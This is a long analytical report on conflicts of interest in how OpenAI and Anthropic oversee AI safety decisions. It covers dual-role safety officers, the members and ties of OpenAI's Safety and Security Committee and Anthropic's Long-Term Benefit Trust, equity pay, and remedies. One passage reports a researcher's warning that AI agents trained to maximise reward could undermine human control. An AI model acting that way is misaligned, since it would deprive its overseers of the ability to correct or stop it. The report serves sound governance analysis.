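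The other main argument for combining the roles is speed. Researchers will stop a training run when their own chief tells them to, but an officer from another department may first have to convince them that the order is serious. Glaese's enforcement of OpenAI's tightened rules in the summer of 2026 gives this argument some support.

Anthropic's six-week delay to its next model also shows that people with commercial responsibilities can accept a costly pause. But Amodei announced it, so it is better evidence about the chief executive than about the RSO. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) credits the company with taking bold stands, sometimes at substantial cost, and describes its safety culture as relatively strong but still inadequate. A good culture may make a dual role less harmful, but outsiders cannot easily observe it, and it can change when people leave.

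The need to act quickly is a reason to let a research leader stop work, but a much weaker reason to let the same person approve it, since an approval can usually wait a few days. Anthropic could let its chief science officer halt any training run at once, and require someone with no research or product role to agree before the work continued. He could still explain the evidence to that person.

The extra approval would take time, and the new approver would sometimes delay a harmless model out of caution or ignorance. A less burdensome step would be to adopt Sharma's proposal that anyone who overrides a pause must sign the decision and record the reasons before the release. An officer in a dual role could do the same for every close ruling and include the strongest argument against it, so the directors could see what he had weighed.

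## Board members and trustees who oversee safety

Directors and trustees can correct a biased safety decision only if they depend less on the company than the people who made the decision. OpenAI gives this responsibility to its Safety and Security Committee (SSC), while Anthropic's board shares it with the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT). Most of these overseers have careers elsewhere and don't depend on the post. But an outside career can also create ties to a developer, for instance when a director's company is one of the developer's customers.

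### The Safety and Security Committee's five members

When OpenAI set up its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) in May 2024, chief executive Sam Altman was one of its nine members and five others worked for him. One of the five, Aleksander Madry, was then head of preparedness and had to help review his own team's work alongside Altman.

In September 2024 Altman and the staff members left the committee. Zico Kolter became chair, with Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman as the other members. None of the four worked for OpenAI. Paul Christiano joined them in September 2026.

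| Member | Background | Main ties to OpenAI or its rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Zico Kolter (chair) | Professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University | Co-founded Gray Swan AI, which tests AI models for weaknesses |
| Adam D'Angelo | Co-founder of Quora, a question-and-answer site | Seat on OpenAI's for-profit board; Quora's Poe service offers chatbots from OpenAI and its rivals; shares in an OpenAI supplier |
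| Paul Nakasone | Retired general, former head of the National Security Agency | Seat on OpenAI's for-profit board; long career in the US military, an OpenAI customer |
| Nicole Seligman | Lawyer, former general counsel of Sony | Seat on OpenAI's for-profit board |
| Paul Christiano | AI safety researcher and government adviser | Former OpenAI employee; former trustee of Anthropic's LTBT |

D'Angelo has the clearest financial tie. The *OpenAI Report Card*, an advocacy site that grades the company's conduct since its restructuring, cites evidence from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that D'Angelo owns shares in the chip company Cerebras. OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with Cerebras about two months after its agreement with California. If the SSC halted a large model and OpenAI then needed less computing power, those shares could lose value. A delay of a few weeks would hardly affect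 a contract of that size, so the tie matters mostly for long halts, and more if his stake is large.

D'Angelo has also acted against management before, as a member of the board that dismissed Altman in November 2023. Altman returned five days later. D'Angelo stayed on the board, while the other two directors who had fired Altman resigned, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*.

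Kolter's testing company could bias him toward either strictness or leniency. Developers who expect strict oversight have more reason to pay for outside testing, but a testing company also has reason not to offend a customer as large as OpenAI. Nakasone's tie is his familiarity with the military. Not For Private Gain asks OpenAI to reveal whether the SSC reviewed the company's contract with the Pentagon. If the committee did, Nakasone was judging a deal with the institution where he spent his career. He would know better than his colleagues how soldiers might use a model, but he might also accept the Pentagon's assurances more readily.

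### Christiano's government post

Christiano is a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that evaluates frontier models. He also helps oversee OpenAI, whose models CAISI may test. The OpenAI Foundation said in a footnote to the announcement of his appointment that he would recuse himself at CAISI from everything related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. Recusal from all evaluations is sensible because a harsh evaluation of an Anthropic model could help OpenAI.

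The recusal protects the government's work from Christiano's role at OpenAI, but it doesn't protect his work at OpenAI from his government role. If CAISI warned that an OpenAI model was dangerous, he could still vote on that model at the SSC, where he would be weighing his own colleagues' finding. He might give it too much credit, though for a committee that oversees safety, that mistake is less serious than giving it too little.

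Christiano also led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains models on people's judgements of their answers. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) warned that training AI agents to get as much reward as they can could lead them to undermine human control, although someone with his background might go easy on methods related to his own. He put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, but stressed that these numbers were very uncertain. He wrote that OpenAI and the rest of the industry were not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

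These views make Christiano unlikely to support rushing a model's release. They could also bias him towards strictness, since a lenient vote would be hard to reconcile with what he has published. He wrote that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that the world should judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". By that standard, his appointment alone is not evidence that OpenAI has become safer.

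### What the restructuring agreements require

OpenAI accepted its main rules on directors' independence in October 2025, when the attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to oppose its restructuring. The restructuring moved its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must also pursue a stated public purpose. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation controls the company and owns a large stake in it.

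The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) keeps the SSC as a committee of the nonprofit. The chair must sit on the nonprofit's board and may not be a director of the company, but can attend its board meetings and receives the information its directors regularly get. In safety and security matters, the company's directors and the SSC's members must consider only the mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. They may not consider shareholders' financial interests "or any other interest". OpenAI also had a year to ensure that one director besides the chair served only on the nonprofit's board.

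OpenAI's mission-only rule for safety decisions is unusually strict. Anthropic's directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the public benefit and the interests of people the company affects, according to its prospectus. If a six-week delay would cost billions of dollars, an Anthropic director can weigh that cost against the danger, but an OpenAI director deciding a safety matter cannot.

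The rule applies only to safety and security matters, so its effect depends largely on which decisions count as such. For example, if the company's board has to choose between spending on a larger model and spending on better monitoring, directors are allowed to consider profit if they call this a budget decision but not if they call it a safety decision. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI has never publicly explained how it makes this distinction. OpenAI has also not published the contract that gives the SSC a right of approval over the company's safety-related actions.

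Even when a decision is plainly about safety, a director could favour a quick release in the name of the mission. OpenAI has suggested that releasing AI broadly is one of the better ways to make it safe, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Altman and the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, compared AI with cars, which society made safer with better roads and seat belt laws rather than by stopping people from driving. A director who accepts this argument can vote for an early release without considering shareholders. The argument may be right, but when the mission and the company's revenue both favour release, people outside the boardroom cannot tell which one persuaded the director.

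Directors may also be unable to ignore money when told to. In the company valuation experiments, the researchers asked advisers to be impartial and paid them for accuracy, but the advisers' valuations still favoured their own side. A legal duty is a stronger incentive than a $3 bonus, because a director can be sued for breaching it, but it still works better against interests that the director notices.

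### The October 2026 deadline

OpenAI had until late October 2026 to find its second nonprofit-only director. In July the company appointed two new directors, David Vélez and Robin Vince, but put each of them on both the nonprofit's board and the company's. Christiano was appointed on 9 September, about seven weeks before the deadline. He votes on the nonprofit's board and is a non-voting observer on the company's.

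Christiano clearly satisfies Delaware's version of the requirement, which was for the nonprofit to have at least two directors, including the SSC's chair, who do not serve on the company's board (Delaware Department of Justice, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025). California's slightly different version calls for "at least one current NFP [nonprofit] director" besides the chair to serve only on the nonprofit's board. If "current" refers to October 2025, Christiano does not qualify because he was not a director then, and one of the existing directors would have had to leave the company's board instead.

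Both states probably intended the looser reading. Even the *OpenAI Report Card*, which accuses the company of doing the bare minimum, counts the deadline as met. But the stricter reading would have changed more. Adding a director left every shared director in place, so D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman, who sit on both boards, still outnumber Kolter and Christiano on the SSC. If one of those three left the company board, OpenAI would satisfy California's wording on either reading, and directors who sit only on the nonprofit board would hold three of the committee's five seats.

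### One director on two boards

Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. As nonprofit directors, they owe their loyalty to the mission and the public, but on the company's board they must also consider shareholders in everything except safety and security.

Suppose a shared director votes in March for a plan to release three models before the company lists its shares. In May, as a member of the SSC, she learns that the second model needs six more weeks of testing. Legally, she must now consider only the mission. But she helped set the schedule, so ordering the delay means admitting it was too tight, and she knows the delay could hurt the listing. A director who serves only on the nonprofit's board would have no earlier vote to defend.

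OpenAI's nonprofit exists partly to restrain the company it controls, and having almost the same people on both boards makes that harder. Shared directors do help the nonprofit control the company and learn what it is doing, and parent companies often put their own directors on subsidiaries' boards for the same reasons. They also spare the nonprofit from fighting the company every time it wants something done. The arrangement works in most corporate groups because parent and subsidiary both want profit.

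The memorandum addresses shared directors' two loyalties through annual training on what they owe each board. The company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers provide the training, so an officer of the company helps teach directors when to disregard the company's interests. Not For Private Gain asks OpenAI to report how its directors manage their two loyalties, including actual cases where these clashed and whether the nonprofit's board has its own lawyers. The answer about lawyers would be useful because a board that relies on the company's lawyers will tend to hear the company's view of what counts as a safety matter.

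In May 2026, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, was asked in court whether the nonprofit had staff for AI safety research. He said that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". That is a fair answer about research staff, but Not For Private Gain raises the concern that it also shows how OpenAI's leaders think of the nonprofit, since a grantmaking body would have little reason to overrule the company on a release.

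Directors who serve only on the nonprofit's board also have a conflict of interest. The Foundation's stake in the company, which pays for its charitable work, is worth close to $200 billion, according to Not For Private Gain. If a strict ruling reduced the company's value by 1%, the Foundation would lose about $2 billion, twice the minimum it planned in March to spend over the following year. The mission-only rule forbids the SSC to consider this loss, because the Foundation is a shareholder. But Kolter and Christiano are helping to run a charity that could fund medical research with that money, so they may find its losses harder to ignore than those of private investors.

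On 16 November 2026, the California Attorney General sued both the Foundation and the company over the July attack on Hugging Face, under state laws on unfair business practices and public nuisance. OpenAI had earlier said that the SSC would oversee its investigation of the attack. If the committee concludes that the company's safeguards were poor, it may help the state win a case against the committee's own parent organisation. All five members face this pressure, including the two without company seats.

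### Directors whose companies are customers

Vélez founded the digital bank Nubank, and Vince runs the bank BNY. *Not For Private Gain* notes that both companies are significant enough customers for OpenAI to profile them on its website, and argues that these relationships may create conflicts of interest. Taylor runs Sierra, which builds AI agents for customer service and is an OpenAI "Frontier Partner", according to the *OpenAI Report Card*. The site also reports that Altman personally holds stakes worth more than $2 billion in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI, and that a House of Representatives committee has opened an investigation.

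A director who runs one of OpenAI's customers could favor either looser or stricter safeguards. A bank that uses OpenAI's models may want the next one soon and may dislike safeguards that block legitimate work. But it would also be among the first targets if criminals used a powerful model to break into computer networks, so its chief executive might be stricter about cybersecurity than a neutral director. A supplier has a clearer incentive, because it sells more when OpenAI grows faster. For safety decisions, owning shares in a supplier such as Cerebras is therefore a more worrying tie than running a company that buys from OpenAI.

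Vélez, Vince, Taylor and Altman are not on the SSC. They can still influence safety through the company's board, which oversees the executives who decide on releases.

The memorandum requires a majority of the company's directors to be independent. An independent director may not be an employee or a manager, and must have no relationship or interest that could compromise his or her judgement, but the company's board decides whether this is so. Altman is the only director who works for OpenAI, so eight of the nine are independent on the narrow definition, which considers only employment. *Not For Private Gain* accepts that the board complies on this definition, but argues that a majority of the directors have ties to OpenAI's business close enough to affect their judgement, through customers they run or interests they hold in the industry.

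The board needs only five independent directors out of nine, so it could decide that three of the eight outsiders had compromising ties and still meet the requirement. Not For Private Gain have asked OpenAI to publish which directors it considers independent and what standard it used. In September 2026, they reported that OpenAI had not disclosed the details of its conflict-of-interest policy either.

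The standard for auditor independence is what a reasonable and informed outsider would conclude. Under the memorandum, the directors judge one another's independence, and outsiders lack the information to judge it themselves. The independence requirement also covers only the company's board. It doesn't apply to Kolter and Christiano, the two SSC members who are supposed to be the most detached, because they have no seats on that board. For them, the memorandum relies on OpenAI's general promise of conflict-of-interest policies.

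### Anthropic's trustees

In 2023, Anthropic introduced a different kind of outside check, a trust. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* described it as an independent body of five "financially disinterested" members. The trustees hold a special class of share that lets them elect directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), an account by the company's outside lawyers, describes the trust as the company's main innovation on the ordinary public benefit corporation.

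Neil Buddy Shah, a global health executive, chairs the trust. Its other members include Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, and Richard Fontaine, a national security expert. Christopher Stubbs, a physicist and former dean of science at Harvard, joined on 21 October 2026, according to CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body*. Anthropic had also appointed Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, but news reports from October do not list him, so it is unclear whether he is still a trustee. The trust is meant to have five trustees, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, so it would be one short without him.

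The existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with Anthropic, as Anthropic explained when Fontaine joined. Shareholders therefore don't make the choice, and nobody outside the trust and the company has a formal say. Trustees may prefer people who think as they do, and candidates Anthropic's executives find difficult may drop out during the consultation. A better test of independence would be whether the trustees have ever appointed someone the executives opposed.

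Trustees may not have a financial stake in Anthropic, which is a stricter rule than any OpenAI accepted for the SSC. What counts as a stake becomes less clear once the public can buy a company's shares. A trustee with $1 million in an index fund might have $20,000 in Anthropic without having chosen to. A 5% fall in the share price would then cost the trustee $1,000, which is too little to matter. Donations could be a larger problem, because a ban on holding shares would not by itself stop a wealthy Anthropic shareholder from giving money to a charity or think tank that a trustee runs. A trustee who hopes for such a gift might hesitate to offend the donor.

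Trustees with no financial stake in the company can still be paid a fee. A fixed fee gives them no reason to care about the share price, but a trustee who depended on the fee might want to keep the job. The fee should therefore be small compared with the trustee's other income, and management should not be able to change it.

The trustees' main tie to management comes from advising the board and Anthropic's leaders on critical decisions, especially those about AI's risks and effects on society. Bernanke will also contribute to the company's economic research, according to Anthropic. If the trustees advised in April that a model may safely do more of the company's research, and in July received a Risk Report defending this use, calling for an external review would cast doubt on their own advice. An external reviewer does not have this problem, which makes the trust's power to approve reviewers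 more valuable.

The trustees matter most when Anthropic defends a model by citing the danger from rivals' models. In that case they must approve the Risk Report, and unlike the executives, they would gain nothing from a release.

It is less certain whether the trustees would notice a weak argument. The prospectus lists AI safety first among the kinds of expertise the trust is intended to have. Mowshowitz judged in October 2026 that the trust still looked like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body", and the backgrounds of its known members support his view. Christiano, one of the first five trustees, was an AI safety researcher, but he left in 2024 for his government post. Trustees without training in AI safety can recognise an evasive answer, but they depend more on Anthropic's staff to know which question to ask.

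Because the trust can elect most of Anthropic's board, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and does not require it to have an independent nominating committee. Anthropic has used this exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on its nominating committee, according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report on KSL.com. The trust's power to elect directors, which was meant to keep the board independent, has therefore made it easier for an executive to help choose board candidates, although the trust makes the final decision on the seats it controls.

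### Distance from money and from management

| | SSC | LTBT |
|---|---|---|
| Financial stake of the body | Its parent, the Foundation, owns a stake worth close to $200 billion | The trust's shares carry no right to profits |
| Financial interests of members | The California memorandum does not ban shares in OpenAI, its suppliers or its customers | No financial stake in Anthropic |
| Ties to management | Three of five members sit on the company's board | Trustees advise the company's leaders |
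| Who chooses members | The Foundation's board, which includes Altman | The existing trustees, in consultation with Anthropic |
| What members may weigh in safety matters | Only the mission | The company's public purpose alongside its other goals |
| Power over a release | Can require a halt to any release | Must approve the Risk Report in one special case |

The LTBT is more independent of financial interests than the SSC, both as a body and in the rules for its members. It is also somewhat more independent of management, because its trustees advise executives but do not sit on a board with them. The SSC has a better rule on what its members may consider, and two of its members have spent their careers on machine learning.

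OpenAI's SSC has more power than Anthropic's trustees, but its members are less independent. An SSC member who owns shares in a supplier can vote on whether to halt a model, while Anthropic's trustees, who own nothing in the company, usually learn of a decision after it has been made. OpenAI could require SSC members to sell their shares in its suppliers or to step aside from decisions that affect those suppliers. Anthropic could send its trustees each Risk Report before the final approval and give them a week to object.

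## Pay and equity tied to the company's value

Anthropic's trustees are not allowed to have a financial stake in the company, but the employees who test and approve its models can own shares worth far more than their salaries. OpenAI also offers shares to its safety staff. An employee who decides to delay a model could therefore lose money, depending on how investors react and when the employee can sell.

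### How shares become money

Technology companies usually give staff two kinds of equity. A restricted stock unit (RSU) is a promise of one share, which the employee receives after staying for an agreed time. A stock option is a right to buy a share at a price fixed in advance. Both usually vest over several years, meaning the employee earns them gradually. Someone who leaves early normally loses the unvested part.

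Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic IPO Prices At $83, Raises A Record $107 Billion* (2026) reports 1.77 billion employee options at Anthropic, with an average purchase price of $2.91, and 1.07 billion unvested RSUs. The blog is a weak source, but its share counts add up to nearly the same total as those in Financer's *Anthropic IPO* (2026), a consumer-finance guide based on the final prospectus. At the 4 December 2026 closing price of $126 a share, the unvested RSUs alone are worth about $135 billion. That averages $25 million for each of Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees, although early and senior staff surely hold much more and recent recruits much less.

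Before a company lists its shares, staff can usually sell theirs only when the company arranges a sale. In 2025 Anthropic offered to buy up to 20% of the shares of anyone who had worked there for at least two years, with a limit of $2 million each, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. It paid the share price set in its funding round two months earlier, which valued the company at $61.5 billion. Because the price was already set, a safety decision in the week of the buyback would not have changed what anyone received. Once a company is listed, its share price can change within minutes as investors react to a safety decision.

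Anthropic's first public prospectus, on 26 October 2026, gave no share price. An amendment on 10 November gave a range of $70 to $78, and the company set the price at $83 on 18 November. The shares began trading on Nasdaq the next day. Mint's *Anthropic's $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* reports that employees could sell 10% of their shares on the first day and can sell another 35% after the first quarterly results. After that, most must use a trading plan, committing in writing to the number of shares, the price and the date at least 30 days before a sale. Anthropic is extending this period to 60 days for many of them.

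Suppose a member of the testing team owned 40,000 vested shares. On the first day she could have sold 4,000 of them for about $389,000 at the closing price of $97.17 (Ekonomist, *Dev halka arzın ardından gözler yapay zeka şirketinin hisselerinde*, 2026, in Turkish). After the first results she could sell another 14,000, worth about $1.76 million at $126. If her findings delayed a model shortly before that sale and the price fell by 1%, she would receive about $17,600 less.

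She would notice that loss, but ordinary market movements matter much more to her. The shares fell as low as $73.85 on 25 November, according to CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades*. Her whole holding was worth $2.95 million at that price and $5.04 million nine days later.

### What a two-month delay would cost Kaplan

Jared Kaplan, who was probably still Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer in April 2026, has a much larger stake. He held 242,351,170 Class A shares on 30 September, according to Financial Express, citing the amended prospectus. That figure includes some options and restricted stock units, so his stake is worth a little less than the share count multiplied by the share price.

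The seven co-founders then sold 23.6 million shares in the offering, as Mascarenhas and Lipschultz report in *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut*. According to Freedom Bunker, they sold equal amounts, about 3.38 million shares or $280 million each. That leaves Kaplan with about 239 million shares. Forbes estimated his wealth at $19.9 billion at the offering price of $83, which implies nearly the same number of shares (Financial Express, *Anthropic IPO Listing LIVE Updates*, 2026).

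| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| Kaplan's shares after the offering | About 239 million |
| All shares outstanding, including the underwriters' extra purchase | About 13.37 billion |
| His part of the company | 1.8% |
| Value of his shares at $126 | $30.1 billion |
| His loss if a two-month delay lowers the price by 1% | $301 million |

The 1% is an assumption, but a reasonable one. If a delay pushed back all of Anthropic's future profits by two months, and investors wanted a return of 10% a year, the company would lose about 1.6% of its value. Delaying one model would postpone only part of those profits, though the company could permanently lose some customers to a rival.

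A safety delay may not lower a developer's share price. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% to $106.45 on 30 November, when it announced that it would delay its next model by at least six weeks, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Kaplan's stake gained about $3.5 billion that day. But the rise had other possible causes. *Anthropic Aktie* (2026), a German investor report, notes that the index provider MSCI was adding the shares to its world indices, which makes index funds buy them, and that an analyst had forecast strong growth.

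A delay can also cost far more than 1%. In summer 2022 Anthropic, then a company of only about 50 employees, finished training its first Claude chatbot, and chief executive Dario Amodei held it back for more safety tests. OpenAI released ChatGPT about three months later. Time's *Inside Anthropic* estimates that the decision probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. Amodei accepted that risk despite his stake as a co-founder, so a large stake evidently does not always lead to a quick release.

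Kaplan also can't sell most of his shares soon. The founders may sell up to 29% of the holdings covered by their agreement after the results for the first quarter of 2027, or by mid-May at the latest, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry*. Most of the rest must wait for the third-quarter results or mid-November. He would lose nothing if a ruling lowered the price in January and it recovered by May, but a ruling in early May could affect the price of his first large sale.

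Amodei, who must also approve Anthropic's Risk Reports, has nearly the same financial interest as Kaplan. Financial Express reports that Amodei held about 245 million shares in September, including some that he only votes on behalf of others. If Kaplan is still the Responsible Scaling Officer, requiring both approvals gives Anthropic two opinions on the evidence, but each comes from someone who would lose about $300 million if the share price fell by 1%.

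### When a self-interested holder would release

Suppose an equity holder cares only about money and has to choose between releasing a model now and testing it for two more months. Let *G* be what the holder gains by releasing now, *L* what the holder would lose in a disaster, and *p* the probability that releasing now causes a disaster that the extra testing would have prevented. The holder releases if *G* is greater than *p* × *L*, or equivalently if *p* is less than *G* ÷ *L*.

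For someone with Kaplan's stake, *G* is the $301 million that a delay would cost. If a disaster made the shares worthless, *L* would be $30.1 billion. This person would release the model whenever the probability of disaster was below 1%.

Society should use the same rule, but count everyone's gains and losses. Suppose releasing two months earlier is worth $50 billion to shareholders and customers together, and the disaster is a pandemic that kills 10 million people. US government agencies often value preventing a death at around $10 million when they assess safety rules, which makes the harm $100 trillion. Society should then tolerate a probability of at most 0.05%, one-twentieth of what the shareholder accepts.

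If a disaster has a 0.3% probability, for example, the holder expects to lose $90 million from it and $301 million from a delay, so he releases the model. The expected harm to society is $300 billion, six times the benefit of the earlier release.

| Who decides | Gain from releasing now | Loss in a disaster | Highest probability they would accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holder whose shares become worthless in a disaster | $301 million | $30.1 billion | 1% |
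| Holder whose shares fall by only a fifth | $301 million | $6 billion | 5% |
| Holder who has given away 80% and cares only about the rest | $60 million | $6 billion | 1% |
| Holder who cannot sell for five years, if the delay lowers the price by 0.1% by then | $30 million | $30.1 billion | 0.1% |
| Society | $50 billion | $100 trillion | 0.05% |

The figures for society are guesses, and a smaller disaster would narrow the gap. A disaster that killed 500,000 people would cause $5 trillion in harm, and society would also accept a 1% probability of it. The conflict is therefore worst for the rarest and largest dangers, the ones safety frameworks are supposed to catch.

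Shareholders have reason to fear a disaster because it could make their shares worthless. But they can lose no more than the company's value, about $1.7 trillion, and the harm to everyone else could exceed that. Shareholders would also lose little if nobody could trace the disaster to the company's model. For example, a criminal who used a chatbot to plan an attack might leave no evidence of it, and the share price might hardly fall.

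Having most of one's wealth in the company can make a selfish person more careful. The calculation so far treated every dollar as equally valuable, but losing everything hurts a person more than a small gain helps. Economists often represent this by assuming that each doubling of wealth is worth the same to its owner. On that assumption, a founder with $30.1 billion in shares and $280 million in cash would accept a probability of only about 0.2%. Someone with half their wealth in shares would accept about 0.7%, and someone with only a small part in shares about 1%.

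Diversification, or spreading one's money across many investments, protects a selfish equity holder from ruin, which makes a disaster less frightening. But it also means that less of the holder's money depends on each safety decision, so they are more likely to act on other motives.

Reputation is one such motive. A scientist who approved a model that caused a pandemic would lose the respect of colleagues and might never work in the field again. To be as cautious as society, the founder in the first row of the table would have to value his reputation and peace of mind at about $570 billion. The tester with 40,000 shares would have to value hers at about $96 million. Some people would not accept having a disaster on their conscience for any sum. For everyone else, the smaller their stake, the less they have to value reputation and conscience to be as cautious as society. Reputation can also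 favour release, since researchers win admiration for capable models.

### The founders' pledge to give their wealth away

Anthropic's seven co-founders have promised to give 80% of their equity to charity, about $112 billion at the offering price, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Kaplan and Amodei were discussing which causes could do the most good as doctoral students, long before they were wealthy, which makes it more likely that they will keep the promise.

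Anthropic's prospectus describes the founders' pledge to donate shares to charity as voluntary and revocable, according to World Journal's *Anthropic上市 7名創辦人80%股權捐做慈善*, a Chinese-language report that draws on Fortune magazine. The founders have not decided when they will give or to whom, and they can use private foundations or donor-advised funds, which are accounts from which donors recommend gifts over time. Because they can revoke the pledge, the founders still have a financial interest in the shares until they hand them over.

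Even a binding pledge would not change a selfish holder's decision rule, because it would reduce the gain from release and the loss from disaster by the same proportion. It would help modestly by reducing the amount of money the holder weighs against reputation and conscience.

The pledge creates a different conflict for a generous shareholder. If Kaplan gives away 80% of his shares, a two-month release delay that lowers their price by 1% would cost his charities about $241 million. If a good health charity saves a life for every $5,000 it receives, that would mean about 48,000 fewer lives saved. He could favour an early release out of concern for those people and still underrate the danger to others. He might also find this bias harder to notice than greed, because his motive would be good.

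According to World Journal, each founder can vote on how to use the founders' joint 50.1% of the vote as long as he or she keeps at least 2% of the Class A shares he or she held when the company listed. Kaplan could therefore give away or sell nearly all of his shares, once the sale restrictions allow it, without losing his say in the company.

### What outsiders know about pay at OpenAI and elsewhere

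OpenAI offered its head of preparedness a salary of about $550,000 plus equity, but the size of the equity grant is not public. If the grant were $4 million, vesting evenly over four years, a 1% fall in OpenAI's value would cost the head $40,000, which is less than a month's salary. Being dismissed after a year would cost $3 million in unvested shares. An employee in this position has much more reason to worry about displeasing the chief executive than about displeasing investors.

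OpenAI's shares are not publicly traded, so its staff depend on the company to arrange sales. The company decides when sales happen and who may take part, which gives management some influence over employees waiting to sell. A safety officer who called for a halt a month before a buyback might worry that the company would postpone the buyback and that her colleagues would blame her.

A stock-market listing would reduce this dependence, but OpenAI does not plan one before 2027, according to Mascarenhas and Lipschultz. Business Today reported that chief executive Sam Altman said the company had delayed the listing to address safety concerns. If so, OpenAI put safety ahead of a large payout for its staff. But technology shares had been falling, and by early December the Wall Street Journal had reported that OpenAI had missed its revenue targets, according to *Anthropic Aktie*. The company may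 therefore also have had commercial reasons to wait.

As a private company, OpenAI does not have to publish what its executives own. Outsiders do not know how many shares Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, or the members of the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) hold, or whether anyone's bonus depends on a release date. A bonus could matter more than shares. A safety lead promised $200,000 for meeting a launch target would lose all of it by delaying the launch, however investors reacted.

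Even less is public about the directors on the Safety and Security Committee (SSC). As a charity, the OpenAI Foundation must report its directors' pay in its annual tax return, but the return can appear long after the year it covers and does not list their investments. Evidence in a lawsuit revealed D'Angelo's shares in the chip supplier Cerebras. Without a public register, outsiders cannot tell whether other members have similar interests.

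Since its listing, Anthropic has disclosed more, but mainly about its most senior people. American rules require listed companies to disclose the shareholdings of directors and the most senior executives. Kaplan's holdings are also public because he sold shares in the offering. If Anthropic made a less senior employee RSO, that person's holdings might never become public. Nor might those of the experts who draft Risk Reports, although their test results may determine the outcome of a close case before it reaches the officer.

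Safety staff at Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon work for companies with large businesses outside frontier AI. A two-month delay to one model should affect those companies' share prices much less than Anthropic's. Safety staff at those four companies may have a smaller financial stake in any single safety decision, even if their shares are worth just as much.

### Stock options for directors

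The form of pay can matter as much as the amount. Stock options may give directors who oversee safety more to gain from good news than to lose from bad news. A director with the right to buy a share for $120 when the price is $126 could make $6 by using the option now. If good news lifted the price to $138, the gain would be $18. If a scandal cut the price to $60, the director would lose only the $6, while someone who owned the share would lose $66. Directors who can use their options soon can also profit from good news this year, even if it later proves false.

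An option's incentive is less lopsided when its exercise price is far below the current share price. An Anthropic employee with an old option to buy at $2.91 has almost as much to lose as a shareholder, whereas a director who received new options at today's price would gain if the price rose but have much less to lose if it fell. Boards could avoid this imbalance by paying directors who oversee safety in cash.

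### Remedies

A developer could pay its safety officer a fixed cash salary large enough to replace the shares, so that the officer would gain nothing when the share price rose. A bonus based on profits would recreate the conflict of interest. Cash pay does little about shares the officer already owns, so it works best for new recruits. It also doesn't remove the officer's loyalty to the company.

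A fixed salary can also bias a safety officer. An officer who gains nothing from a release but could lose her career over a disaster has a selfish reason to delay every model. If a delay would cost customers and shareholders $50 billion, she may give that loss too little weight. Another person could check her decisions for excessive caution, just as someone should check for leniency in the decisions of an officer who owns shares.

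**Long deferral.** The company could instead give the officer shares that she cannot sell for five years. By then, investors may have forgotten a two-month delay but would probably know about a serious accident. In the table, this cuts the accident risk that a selfish holder would accept from 1% to 0.1%, much closer to society's 0.05%. This assumes that the delay's effect on the price fades to a tenth of its original size. If a delay made Anthropic lose its lead for good, as may have happened in 2022, deferral would help much less.

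The officer should keep her shares even if she resigns or the company dismisses her. Otherwise, the company could threaten to take them away at any time during a five-year wait.

Anthropic's trading plans prevent most staff from selling quickly when they learn of a problem, but they do not stop a planned sale from influencing someone's safety decisions. An officer who has arranged to sell $2 million of shares on 1 March knows in February that a strict ruling could cost her $20,000 if it briefly lowered the share price by 1%. If she instead sold $100,000 on each of 20 dates, the same fall around one of them would cost her $1,000. Anthropic could require its safety staff to spread their sales this way at almost no expense.

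**Blind trusts.** In a blind trust, an independent manager controls a person's investments without telling the owner what they are. This would help only after the manager had sold the developer's shares, because until then the officer would know the trust held them. Kaplan cannot sell most of his shares before November 2027, and a manager bound by the same restriction could not sell them for him. For an ordinary employee with no such restriction, selling the shares directly is simpler.

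Recusal means leaving a decision to someone else. It works well for narrow interests, such as a director's shares in a supplier, because they affect only some decisions. A Responsible Scaling Officer with a large stake in Anthropic would have to step aside from nearly every important ruling, so the company might as well appoint another officer. If Kaplan left a ruling to Amodei, someone with a similar stake would still decide it. The substitute would need to hold no shares and have enough technical knowledge or advice to understand the tests.

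**Disclosure.** In experiments, disclosing a conflict of interest sometimes made advice worse, so disclosure should not be the only remedy. It is still useful when the recipient can act on it. The safety officer could tell the board and the trust how many shares she owns, when her next ones vest and when she plans to sell. If a decision could go either way, the board could then schedule it away from her sale date or ask someone without shares to make it. A public version could give the value of her shares as a broad range, such as $1 million to $5 million, to protect her privacy.

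## Appointment, removal and protection from dismissal

A safety officer with a $4 million share grant would lose far more if her employer dismissed her than if a strict ruling lowered the share price by 1%. Her financial risk from being strict therefore depends largely on who can dismiss her and for what reasons.

### Why dismissal can matter more than appointment

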